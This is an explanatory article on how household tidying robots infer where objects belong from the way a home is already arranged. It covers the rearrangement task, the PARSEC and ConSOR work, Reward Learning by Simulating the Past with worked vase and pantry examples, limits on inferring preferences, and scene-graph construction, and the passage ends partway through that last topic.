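# How robots learn where things belong from the way a home is already arranged

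## What it means to put things where they belong

Suppose a household robot is putting away a jar of peanut butter in a pantry with pasta and rice on one shelf, jam and honey on another, bread and crackers on a third, and nothing on the fourth. The jar would fit on any shelf, but the residents would look for it on only one or perhaps two, and they haven't told the robot which. A tidying robot faces this problem with nearly every object it picks up, and for roughly a decade researchers have tried to infer the answer from how residents have already arranged their things.

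Robotics researchers use the term "rearrangement" for the wider task of moving objects so that a room reaches a wanted state. Examples include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a shelf. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gave the task its standard form, proposing it as a common problem on which research groups could compare their robots and simulated agents. In that form, someone else decides where the objects should go before the robot or agent starts.

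### A goal that someone supplies, and a goal the robot must infer

In Batra and colleagues' definition, a robot must use its own sensors to bring a room from a starting state to any one of a set of acceptable goal states. The task's designer describes that set to the robot in a goal specification, which can be a list of coordinates, a picture of the finished room, a sentence, or a set of formal conditions such as "plate on table". In a fifth form, the robot explores the room in its finished state and is later asked to "make it like it was before".

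These forms differ in how much they specify. A photograph doesn't show where anything out of view should go, and a sentence usually fits several arrangements. Still, a person has already decided where the jar goes, and the robot has to recognise objects, plan and handle them. Researchers continue to set the task this way. In the room-tidying tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), for example, a household memory specifies where belongings go.

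The goal "make it like it was before" comes closest to learning from an arranged home. It works well when the robot has seen the kitchen clean, but the robot can't use it to decide where to put a jar added since then.

*ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) studies a robot that must put objects away without a specification of where they belong. The robot receives a set of places that can hold objects, some objects already in place, and some still to put away. It has to work out the residents' scheme from the objects in place and then extend it to the rest. For example, a new box of oatmeal should go near the half-finished cereal. But a few objects on a few shelves may fit more than one scheme. The paper's test scenes use four: grouping things by kind, by the department of a shop that sells them, or by what a person can do with them, and putting one of everything in each container,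 as when packing lunches.

A robot that has to infer the goal can also fail by inferring the wrong one. If a robot has a photograph of the finished pantry and still puts a jar on the wrong shelf, it has misperceived or mishandled something. Without the photograph, a robot can recognise the jar and place it neatly but still choose the wrong shelf because it misunderstood how the pantry is organised. It can't find this mistake by comparing the finished shelf with the goal, because the only goal it has is its own guess.

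### The basic terms, in one pantry

The most usable definitions come from Ramachandruni and Chernova's (2025) *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, which introduced the PARSEC benchmark. A surface is any place that can hold objects, such as a shelf, drawer, table, or box. An arrangement is a set of pairs, A = {(x, s)}, where x is an object and s is the surface it is on or in. The pantry's arrangement includes (bread, bottom-left shelf) and (pasta, top-left shelf). Surfaces are fixed within a home but differ between homes, and an object can be anything with a name. Two arrangements are easy to compare because the pairs leave out details such as where on the shelf the bread sits and which way it faces.

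The robot uses two kinds of arrangement as evidence. Past arrangements are how the same resident arranged things before, and the current arrangement is what is already in place when the robot starts work. (Robotics papers usually call these "prior scene context" and "current scene context", and call the resident a "user".) In Ramachandruni and Chernova's peanut butter illustration, a resident has kept the jar on different shelves at different times and now wants it on the bottom left, next to the bread, because sandwich ingredients and snacks go together there. A simplified, invented version of the pantry shows how the two kinds of evidence combine.

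| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrangement 1 | pasta, rice | bread, peanut butter | jam, honey | tinned soup |
| Past arrangement 2 | pasta | jam, honey | bread, peanut butter | tinned soup |
| Current arrangement | pasta, rice | jam, honey | bread, crackers | empty |

A robot that counts shelves in the past arrangements alone finds a tie, because the peanut butter was on the top right once and the bottom left once. The current arrangement alone leaves a different tie, because peanut butter is a spread in a jar, like the jam and honey, but is also something people eat on bread. Together, the arrangements make the bottom left a fairly clear choice, because the jar stood beside the bread each time and the bread is there now. In real homes, many residents accept several places for the same thing, and Ramachandruni and Chernova point to this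 flexibility as a particular source of difficulty.

Placement accuracy is the share of objects to be placed that the robot puts on the surface the resident chose. If the shopping bag holds peanut butter, oatmeal, crackers and tinned tomatoes, and the robot gets three of them right, its placement accuracy is 75 per cent. Objects already in the pantry are not counted. The measure is simple but somewhat harsh, because it compares the robot's work with one arrangement, whereas the definition in Batra and colleagues allows a set of acceptable ones. If the robot puts a jar beside the jam and the resident chose another surface, the placement counts as a miss even if the resident would have been content with it, and it lowers the score as much as putting the jar in the bathroom cabinet would.

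### Most homes, this home, and what residents would mind

"Where does the peanut butter belong?" combines several questions that call for different evidence. One is where people generally keep peanut butter. They keep it with food, in a kitchen or a pantry, and a robot can expect this before it has seen anything of a particular home. This expectation, called a commonsense prior, is enough to choose the pantry but gives little information about which shelf to use.

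Where an object belongs depends on the home. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mugs, which some people want by the kettle and others want in a cabinet. In the study, 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rated how well statements such as "I placed items where most people would expect to find them" and "I placed each item based on my everyday routine" described what they had done. The ratings supported treating common expectation and personal habit as separate influences on the same person's choices. People form habits in their own kitchens, but the participants were dragging images around rooms that were not theirs, so the study probably understates the influence of habit.

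A person's habits can contradict common expectations. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes one person who keeps things in view to avoid forgetting them, and another who displays loved objects and hides the rest. In the first person's home, the peanut butter may well be kept on the counter, and a robot that follows what most people do will keep putting it away.

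Not every observed detail should be treated as a personal habit, though. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) describes the trade-off for the related task of finding things. A robot that adapts to the individual risks learning from noise where nearly everyone behaves alike, but one that never adapts misses what it could have learned about residents who differ. For the peanut butter, this suggests using the commonsense prior to choose the room and the home itself to choose the shelf.

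Residents may object to a placement that is sensible by general standards. If two flatmates each have their own shelf in a shared pantry, the empty shelf is the wrong place for the peanut butter when it belongs to the flatmate who didn't buy the jar. Or one resident may be allergic to peanuts, and the other keeps them well away from the bread. Such objections reflect household norms, the unwritten rules that residents follow, or expect others to follow, about their things and rooms. Collin and Ayub note that these rules develop over time, possibly through conflict.

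A list of usual places does not fully capture a norm, because a norm can also forbid moving something or forbid using a place that has stood empty for months. Batra and colleagues partly account for this with a "do no harm" test, which gives a score of zero to a robot that completes its task but disturbs the rest of the room. The test covers objects outside the task, and the task designer decides what counts as harm, whereas in a home the residents decide and may disagree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *LUDIUS*, a simulated test of AI models in charge of a household robot, that models tended to do worse when they had to reconcile competing interests or keep a request within household rules.

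### Why residents do not just write a list

Older systems asked residents to name a place for every object, an approach that *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) calls "tedious and impractical". *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century* (Arnold, Graesch and colleagues, 2017) documents the possessions of 32 families in and around Los Angeles. The first home analysed had 2,260 visible objects in two bedrooms and the living room. At ten seconds an object, naming a place for each would take more than six hours. The count leaves out the kitchen, as well as anything inside drawers, boxes and cabinets, where a tidying robot most needs directions.

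These were American households with children in the early 2000s. A person living alone would have a shorter list, but it would still go out of date. Arnold and colleagues estimate that each new child adds 30 per cent to a family's possessions during the preschool years alone. Ramachandruni and Chernova make the same objection to detailed instructions in general, because such instructions burden the resident, who has to repeat them for new objects and new homes.

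A resident could shorten the list by naming categories, or by giving a few examples and letting the robot generalise, as Wu and colleagues do. But the robot would again have to infer where unlisted objects go, such as where to put peanut butter when it has only been told that bread goes on the bottom left.

People are also poor judges of what a robot needs to be told. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a robot about household objects while tidying a mock home. When participants had to choose what to teach, they rated the burden of keeping track of what the robot still lacked at 4.67 on a seven-point scale. When the robot asked questions, the rating fell to 2.87 if it asked after the tidying and 2.72 if it asked during it. The questions made keeping track easier but hardly changed the overall workload.

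The interviews explain the difficulty better than the ratings do. One participant did not know what kind of knowledge the robot needed. Another said that an object's use and usual place were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own", because they seemed obvious. The sample was small, and all the participants were between 19 and 33. Even so, such omissions are a problem for any method that relies on instructions, because a tidying robot has to know where things usually go.

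A robot could avoid both the list and the inference by imposing its own sensible order, with jars beside jars and packets beside packets, but the resident would then reach for the peanut butter and not find it. Kartik Ramachandruni, then a doctoral student, gave this as a reason for the *ConSOR* work in Georgia Tech's *New Robot Learns Object Arrangement Preferences Without User Input* in October 2023. The researchers did not want a robot to distress residents by rearranging their home without knowing their preferences, nor did they want residents to have to explain exactly how to organise everything. He was describing a motive, not reporting measured distress, but the reasoning is plausible because residents can see a mess at once, whereas they discover a neatly misplaced object only when they need it. Ramachandruni also allowed that a robot unable to choose between several ways of organising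 a home might do better to ask.

### The order of the job

The robot first has to record which objects are on which surfaces and judge which of those places the residents intended. A mug on the floor beside the sofa, for example, is probably not evidence of a preference in the way that bread on its shelf is. The robot then uses this record and the commonsense prior to infer where the new object belongs. This step relies on the idea that the state of a home contains information about what the people in it want, which AI researchers have also pursued outside robotics.

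The robot then places the object or leaves it alone. In Collin and Ayub's method, the robot decides whether to place an object before deciding where, and they call the option of leaving it unplaced abstention. A light bulb in the grocery bag doesn't belong in the pantry, so a method that must choose one of the four shelves will always get it wrong. The last step is testing, which requires knowing where the resident would have put the same object on the same shelves, an answer the robot has not seen.

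## Why an arranged home is evidence of what its residents want

By the time a robot arrives, people have usually lived in a home for months or years. They have put things down, moved them, mended some and thrown others away, so the rooms already reflect much of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, based on this observation, for inferring preferences from a single look at a room.

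Someone who asks a robot to go to the far door rarely adds that it should not break the vase on the way. The things a robot should leave alone far outnumber the things it should do, and people forget to mention them because they are already as people want them. Shah and colleagues proposed that the robot infer these missing instructions from the state of the room.

### How much an intact vase proves

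Suppose the vase stands in a hallway that its owner, Alice, walks through every day. She has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it on any given day if she is indifferent to it, and a 1 per cent chance if she is careful. A robot arrives after 20 days and finds the vase intact. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, if Alice is indifferent, and 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, if she is careful. The robot should multiply its odds that Alice cares by the ratio of these probabilities, about 6.7. If it started at even odds, it is now 87 per cent confident that she cares. If it started by assuming that only one person in ten cares about vases, it is now 43 per cent confident.

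Each day without an accident multiplies the odds that Alice cares about the vase by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so five days multiply them by 1.6 and sixty days by about 300. This applies only to days when she could have broken it. If the vase stands in a room that nobody enters, it survives whether or not she cares, and the odds stay the same. If she passes it on only two of the 20 days, the odds are multiplied by 1.2.

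In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), a plainer account of the work, Shah and Krasheninnikov infer what people want from the effort it took to keep a home as it is. Keeping a vase intact takes care, so an intact vase suggests that the resident wants it that way. Dust gathers whatever the resident wants, so a dusty vase isn't evidence that she likes dust. A clean floor in a busy room shows that people care about keeping it clean, because someone indifferent would eventually have walked across it in dirty shoes. The same reasoning explains why doing nothing is often a sensible default for a robot, since most changes to a room that people have already arranged to suit themselves will make it worse.

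People seem to reason about one another in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger proposed that observers judge what an unseen person was thinking by reconstructing the events that left the physical evidence. In *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) argue that social and physical reasoning work together in this way from early in life.

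### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

The vase calculation used two invented breakage rates. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), derives such rates from what Alice might want. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares, where the robot knows the consequences of every action. A state s is a full description of the room at one moment. A list of features f(s), which the researchers wrote by hand, records what might matter about that state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The reward function, a formula that gives each state a number for how much someone wants it, is a weighted sum of these features:

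r(s; θ) = θ · f(s)

The robot has to find the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases, for instance, means that Alice dislikes them.

The robot starts with a guess at the weights and works out how Alice would behave if the guess were right. It assumes she is noisily rational, meaning she usually picks the better action but sometimes makes a mistake, and makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. Her probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect from it. Given two actions, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its Q is 1 unit higher, and 99 per cent of the time if its Q is 5 units higher.

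The robot has not seen any of this behaviour. It sees only s₀, the room as it is on arrival, and it assumes that Alice has been acting there for T time steps. So it considers every past τ, meaning every sequence of states and actions that could have ended in s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), over all pasts τ that end in s₀

If we assume Alice doesn't care about vases, many of her simulated walks go straight through the vase, so the walks that leave it intact have a lower total probability.

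The robot then adjusts the weights to make the observed room more probable. The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises that probability fastest:

∇ ln P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln P(τ | θ)

The robot works out how to change the weights to make each past more likely, then averages those changes, giving more influence to pasts that are more probable given the room. In a room without chance events, the change for one past is the features that occur in it minus the features predicted from the current weights. If the pasts that fit the room contain fewer broken vases than predicted, the weight on broken vases falls. The robot repeats this until the weights settle. Shah and colleagues avoid listing every past separately by using dynamic programming, which computes the stretches that pasts share once and reuses them. They also add a prior that keeps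 each weight near zero unless the evidence moves it.

The inferred reward is not much use alone. The robot chose it to explain why the room looks as it does, so it will tend to rate the present room as the best one and favour doing nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add it to the reward that expresses the instruction:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

Here θ_spec holds the weights in the instruction, and λ sets how much the instruction counts against the inferred preferences.

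### Five rooms, and two penalties on change

Other researchers had tried to prevent unwanted damage by penalising robots for changing their surroundings, but this can make a robot too cautious. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot asked for coffee might buy it instead of making it, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties and with a robot that simply followed the instruction. One penalty applies to any change in the room's features from how the robot found them. The other, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing, so it mainly discourages irreversible acts. In these tests, RLSP had access to Alice's starting state.

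| Test room | Instruction alone | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
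| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route runs through a vase. Alice had walked around the vase, so RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight and the robot goes around it too. Both penalties also keep the robot from breaking the vase.

The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place and the room stops changing. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain the room, but it puts a negative weight on a broken train.

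In the apple room, the robot receives no instruction. The room has trees and a basket holding two apples that were not there when Alice started. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage the robot from acting.

The battery room contains a train that stops unless someone replaces its battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and one remains. When the instruction mentions only the purple door, using up the last battery counts as damage under both penalties, so the robot lets the train run down. The RLSP robot delivers the battery, but partly for a wrong reason. It infers both that Alice wants the train running and that she wants fewer batteries, because the room fits either preference almost equally well. Similarly, if a pantry has run out of pasta, the residents may love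 pasta or may have wanted to get rid of it.

RLSP fails in the last room, where the vase is far from any sensible route for Alice but directly in the robot's way. As in the calculation with the unvisited room, the intact vase is almost no evidence that Alice cares about it, so the robot gives it a weight near zero and walks through it. Both penalties protect the vase. A penalty on change is therefore safer for objects that residents rarely go near, such as a box on top of a wardrobe, but less useful where residents want something done.

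Shah and colleagues designed each room to demonstrate one property of RLSP, so the table shows what the method can do but not how often it would succeed in ordinary rooms.

### Not knowing when or where the resident started

A robot in a real home would not know what the rooms looked like when the residents moved in, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that treated every possible starting state as equally likely. The robot became less sure about the vase, because many of the pasts it now considered gave Alice no chance to break the vase. It also gave less weight to apples, since some might already have been in the basket. It still behaved well in every room where it had done so before.

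In the room with the far-away vase, it helped that the robot was uncertain where Alice had started. She might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. The unbroken vase was therefore evidence of what she wanted, and the robot avoided it. The uncertainty also corrected a smaller error. With a known start, RLSP had inferred a slight liking for carpets, only because the few routes that fitted the evidence happened to cross one.

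The length of time the robot assumes Alice has been acting matters more. When it assumed too short a time, its performance fell, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When it assumed too long a time, it still inferred correctly what it should not do, but it got worse at inferring what to do. For example, if Alice had 100 time steps and collected only two apples, the robot would infer that she didn't want apples much. In the battery room, the only past that fitted was one in which Alice waited until the 98th step to replace the battery.

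Shah and colleagues conclude that assuming the wrong time span does little harm, because the robot's performance falls back towards what it would have achieved with the instruction alone. That is reasonable for their rooms, where Alice did care about the fragile things, but the vase example is a reason for more caution. A robot that assumes 60 days when the true figure is five multiplies its odds that Alice cares about the vase by 300 instead of 1.6, and if she is indifferent, it will guard a vase that nobody values. The researchers also note that this result may be specific to gridworlds, and that people in the real world make long plans that a robot might see only part of.

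### Simulating backwards

RLSP works only where a computer can list every state of the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples possible pasts instead of summing over all of them. The algorithm starts from the observed state and steps backwards. One neural network predicts the action the person had just taken, and another predicts the state in which they took it. Repeating these steps produces a plausible past. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, with the simulated person acting on the algorithm's current estimate of their reward.

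The difference between the features in the backward and forward runs gives the change in the weights. Suppose the guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Alice breaks it in the forward runs, but the backward runs start from an intact vase, so the weight on broken vases falls.

Another network learned the features from examples of how the simulated environment behaves, so nobody had to write them by hand. Lindner and colleagues kept the reward a simple weighted sum because a more flexible formula would allow a trivial explanation of a single observed state. The robot could conclude that the person wants exactly this state and no other, and a pantry robot would then have no basis for placing a new jar.

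They tested the method on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah" that runs and a one-legged "hopper". They first trained a controller on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP a few states from its runs. The table gives average scores when the algorithm saw one state. "Matching the state" is a simplified version that only rewards resemblance to the state it saw. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken in that state and the state that followed.

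| Task | Controller trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful in each task but performed far worse than the trained controller. Its pendulum score is especially uncertain, with a standard error of 299 over three runs. Surprisingly, matching the state beat Deep RLSP in three of the four tasks. A single frame of a running cheetah, which includes the speed of its joints, seems to specify running quite well.

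The full Deep RLSP method was useful for learning less obvious skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well, while simpler versions of the method learned nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match it closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that because a balancing cheetah's joints are moving slowly, most other explanations, such as a flip, can be ruled out, whereas a cheetah in mid-air could have got there in many ways.

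They also returned to the gridworlds with the original hand-written features, where Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had. Matching the state failed. The robot concluded that it should not use up batteries, and it avoided the furthest apple tree because it was also rewarded for standing where Alice had stood. Copying a state works when the state shows what people want, but goes wrong when it is a by-product of something they were doing. A shelf of jars is probably closer to the first case, which may be why tidying robots can often use past and current arrangements directly, as Ramachandruni and Chernova do, without reconstructing how each jar reached its shelf.

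Deep RLSP learned to run the environment backwards but still relied on a simulator to run it forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour worked in the model but failed in the actual environment. The backward predictions also accumulated errors, so the simulated pasts were at most ten steps long, while a kitchen's past covers thousands of actions.

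### Later attempts to read the past from a snapshot

RLSP assumes that the robot arrives when Alice has finished, but in a home it may well arrive when she is halfway through clearing the table. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that lets the observed moment fall anywhere between start and goal. It also considers pasts of any length, where RLSP uses a fixed time span. The algorithm borrows a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because few rays traced forwards from a lamp would reach it. In a grid of 49 squares, ten samples for each possible goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000.

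In one test, which resembles an interrupted chore, someone is spelling a word with lettered blocks when a fire alarm makes them leave. The observer has to infer the intended word and which blocks the person had touched. Across this and other tasks, the algorithm's answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. But the algorithm chooses from a list of possible goals, so it can identify what a person was doing more readily than what they would want left alone.

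Other researchers have studied the events themselves. Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *Abductive Action Inference*, trained models to predict which human actions had led to the state in a single image. In the *MARPLE* benchmark (2024), the task was to identify which resident of a simulated household was responsible for an event, and both automated methods tested did worse than people. According to *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), an unbounded number of past events could have produced the scene in an ordinary photograph. It adds thermal and ultraviolet images, which show traces such as body heat on a chair or skin oils on a surface. These traces fade within seconds or minutes, so they can help explain why a mug is on the table now but not why the mugs are kept by the kettle.

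In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), the robot receives several recordings of a person's behaviour instead of a single snapshot, along with a vague request such as "Prepare an apple". A single recording would still not be enough to identify the relevant preference, because each may show several regularities at once.

### The room as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give another explanation of why a room carries information, treating many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and shoes lined up at the entrance could have been left in a heap. In their main example for rooms, people can reach a destination by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine. People must have gone around it on purpose,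 so the robot should do the same.

Here the options are all the states in which the room might have been. The probability that people left it in state s is

P(s | r) = exp(β · R(s)) / Σ exp(β · R(s′)), over all possible states s′

where R(s) is the average reward of the pasts that end in s, and β expresses how reliably people choose what they prefer.

This resembles RLSP but gives different answers. Suppose two pasts lead to the same room, one with a reward of 4 for Alice and the other with a reward of 0. In a room without chance events, RLSP takes the exponential of each reward and adds them, which gives e⁴ + e⁰, or about 55.6. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards first and then take the exponential, which gives e², or about 7.4, with β set to 1. (Both figures still need to be divided by a total.) The zero-reward past adds little to RLSP's sum, because Alice would seldom have followed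 it, but it halves the average in the other formula. RLSP seems the better account of how rooms come about, since an improbable history should count less than a probable one.

Treating the arrangement as a choice is more useful because it exposes the assumption that the robot knows which options the resident had. Nobody observes those options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong set may infer the wrong reward. If Alice can't reach the top shelf of the pantry, leaving it empty doesn't show that she dislikes using it, but a robot that assumes she could have filled it will conclude that she does.

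### Arrangements nobody wanted

The unreachable shelf is one example of a constraint. Residents also put things where the sockets are, where the landlord allows a hook, or in the only cupboard that is large enough. In principle, RLSP can discount such placements, because a past that Alice could not have carried out has zero probability, but the robot must know about the constraint. Lindner and colleagues say they simulate actions because the robot has to separate what a person deliberately designed from what the person could not control. In a home, the relevant facts include a resident's height and the terms of a lease, which a robot could not easily learn from a camera.

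Neglect is harder to handle, because the resident could have acted and did not. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so its messiness is weak evidence of how clean he wants it. A model that assumes Bob is noisily rational expects him to have tidied if he valued tidiness, unless it includes the other demands on his time. If it leaves out his job, it will attribute the mess to his preferences rather than to exhaustion. A robot therefore needs more than a single look at a room to tell temporary mess from objects in their intended places.

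Some arrangements predate the residents. Suppose a former tenant left a spice rack by the window, and a new resident who dislikes it has a 2 per cent chance of moving it on any day, while one who is content never moves it. If the rack is still there after a week, the odds that the resident is content rise by a factor of only 1.15, but after 100 days they rise by a factor of about 7.5. An inherited arrangement therefore becomes evidence of what the resident wants over time, and faster if it is easy to change. A built-in cupboard may provide almost no evidence even after ten years. A robot that wrongly assumes the present resident installed the rack will, from the first day, overestimate how strongly its position reflects what the resident wants.

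In a shared home, the arrangement may be mostly one person's work. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single person shaped the environment, whereas in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another. If one flatmate does all the putting away, the kitchen reflects where that person wants things, and perhaps what the others have stopped objecting to. A robot that treated the household as a single resident would mistake the result of an unequal division of labour for a shared preference. Lindner and colleagues expect that modelling several people will require new algorithms.

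Someone may also have put an object where it is so that another person would notice it. In *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023) found that people in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, could infer what such a placement was meant to communicate without agreeing on a convention beforehand. For example, an umbrella hung on the front door handle may be a reminder about rain. Hanging it there was deliberate and took effort, so the placement passes the test that Shah and Krasheninnikov propose, but it does not show where umbrellas belong.

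### Preferences and mistakes

All these cases assume the robot could find the right preference if it knew enough about what happened. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not be enough to determine their preferences.

"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" models a person as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's competence, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A resident who keeps mugs by the kettle may want them there and act sensibly, may want them in the cabinet and reliably do the opposite, or may want nothing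 and act from blind routine. All three explanations fit everything the robot could observe, so watching for longer can't show which is correct. Without further assumptions, a robot that acts on one of them risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants exactly what she does at each moment" takes little more code than a description of what she does. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants, takes hardly any extra code. They prove these results for any reasonable programming language, but argue only informally that the true explanation is more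 complex than the absurd ones, mainly because human biases are numerous and hard to specify.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, that do not come from observation alone.

RLSP makes an assumption of this kind. It treats Alice as noisily rational, which fixes the planner in advance and leaves only the reward to infer. As a result, it cannot account for systematic error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many actions, but if Alice always means to return the scissors to the drawer and always forgets, the robot will infer that she likes them on the counter. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as impatience, but someone first has to decide which tendencies count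 as biases.

Even when a person plans well, many reward functions can fit their behaviour, and other assumptions address this narrower ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that identifies the reward exactly if some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every state. This is a strong requirement for a home. If that behaviour were leaving everything alone, it would have to earn zero reward in both a spotless kitchen and a filthy one. The condition is also incompatible with a reward that depends only on the state of the room, as Shah and colleagues' does, because such a reward would then have to be zero everywhere.

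If a robot's job is to put the peanut butter where the resident would have put it, it only needs to predict what the resident would do, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant their observer perfect prediction. The robot need not decide whether the habit is wise. Their objection matters when residents want the robot to do better than they do, such as by putting the scissors in the drawer they keep forgetting to use. The robot then needs either an assumption about which habits are mistakes or guidance from the resident.

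### Keeping the room as it is while changing it

A tidying robot is meant to change the room, but the preferences it infers from the room mostly favour leaving things as they are. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour cleaning it, even when the instruction does. When the two rewards are added, λ sets their relative weight. If the instruction has too little weight, the robot does nothing, and if it has too much, the vase is again at risk.

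In the experiments, Shah and colleagues could tune λ because they knew the true reward. Lindner and colleagues increased the influence of the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed, relying on the instructions in the test rooms being deliberately bad. A household robot would not know the true reward and could not assume that its instructions were bad.

Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the starting guess about what Alice wants, then updating that guess from the room. This method rests on a mistake about why people give instructions, although it looks more principled than adding. Alice asks for something because the room is not yet as she wants it, so her request will differ predictably from the preferences that already shaped the room. In tests, the two methods performed about equally well, though adding was slightly more robust.

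A more promising idea is to split the inferred reward into one part for the task Alice was pursuing, such as walking to the black door, and another for what she wanted to keep unchanged along the way, such as the vase. The robot would combine only the second part with its instruction, which would also make it less likely to start picking apples when Alice has asked for something else. Shah and colleagues suggest finding the split by comparing several people, or one person at different times, since the wish to keep vases whole stays the same as tasks change. They did not build this. They also suggest that the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

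Whether the robot can put away the peanut butter without spoiling the residents' arrangement depends on which features it uses to describe the pantry. It could count the objects on each shelf or record which foods are kept together, and both descriptions fit the pantry as the robot finds it. If it counts objects, the residents seem to want the empty shelf kept empty, and adding the jar to any shelf spoils the arrangement. If it records which foods are kept together, it can put the jar beside the bread and preserve the arrangement.

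## Recording where things are and telling intended places from temporary ones

To learn how residents group their food, a robot first has to turn camera images of the pantry into a list of items and their locations. It then has to judge which of those locations the residents chose on purpose, because a jar on its usual shelf and a jar that someone put down to answer the phone look the same in the list.

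### From camera images to a list of objects and surfaces

Many systems first build a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and furniture and whose links are relations such as "on" and "in". *RAG-3DSG* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a series of images that record both colour and distance. One program outlines every object in an image without naming it. Another converts the contents of each outline into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for things that look alike. The system then uses the distance measurements to turn each outline into a cloud of points in the room. If that cloud overlaps one from an earlier image and their embeddings are similar, the system merges the two into one object.

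A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, captions each object. A language model then picks a relation for each pair of nearby objects from eight options, including "on", "in", "part of" and "near". A tidying robot can get an arrangement from the resulting graph by keeping only the "on" and "in" links between objects and surfaces.

Many errors come from partial views. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a vase stands in front of a table, and the model captions several pictures of the table as a vase. To check for such errors, their system redraws each object's point cloud from the best of 64 virtual camera positions, captions the new image, and compares that caption with the old ones. A model then recaptions the objects whose captions disagree most, using the name of the nearest reliably identified object as a hint. The hint should usually help, but it could mislead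 a tidying robot. If someone has left a medicine bottle among the drinks, the hint makes the model more likely to call it a drink, and the robot would then miss that it is misplaced.

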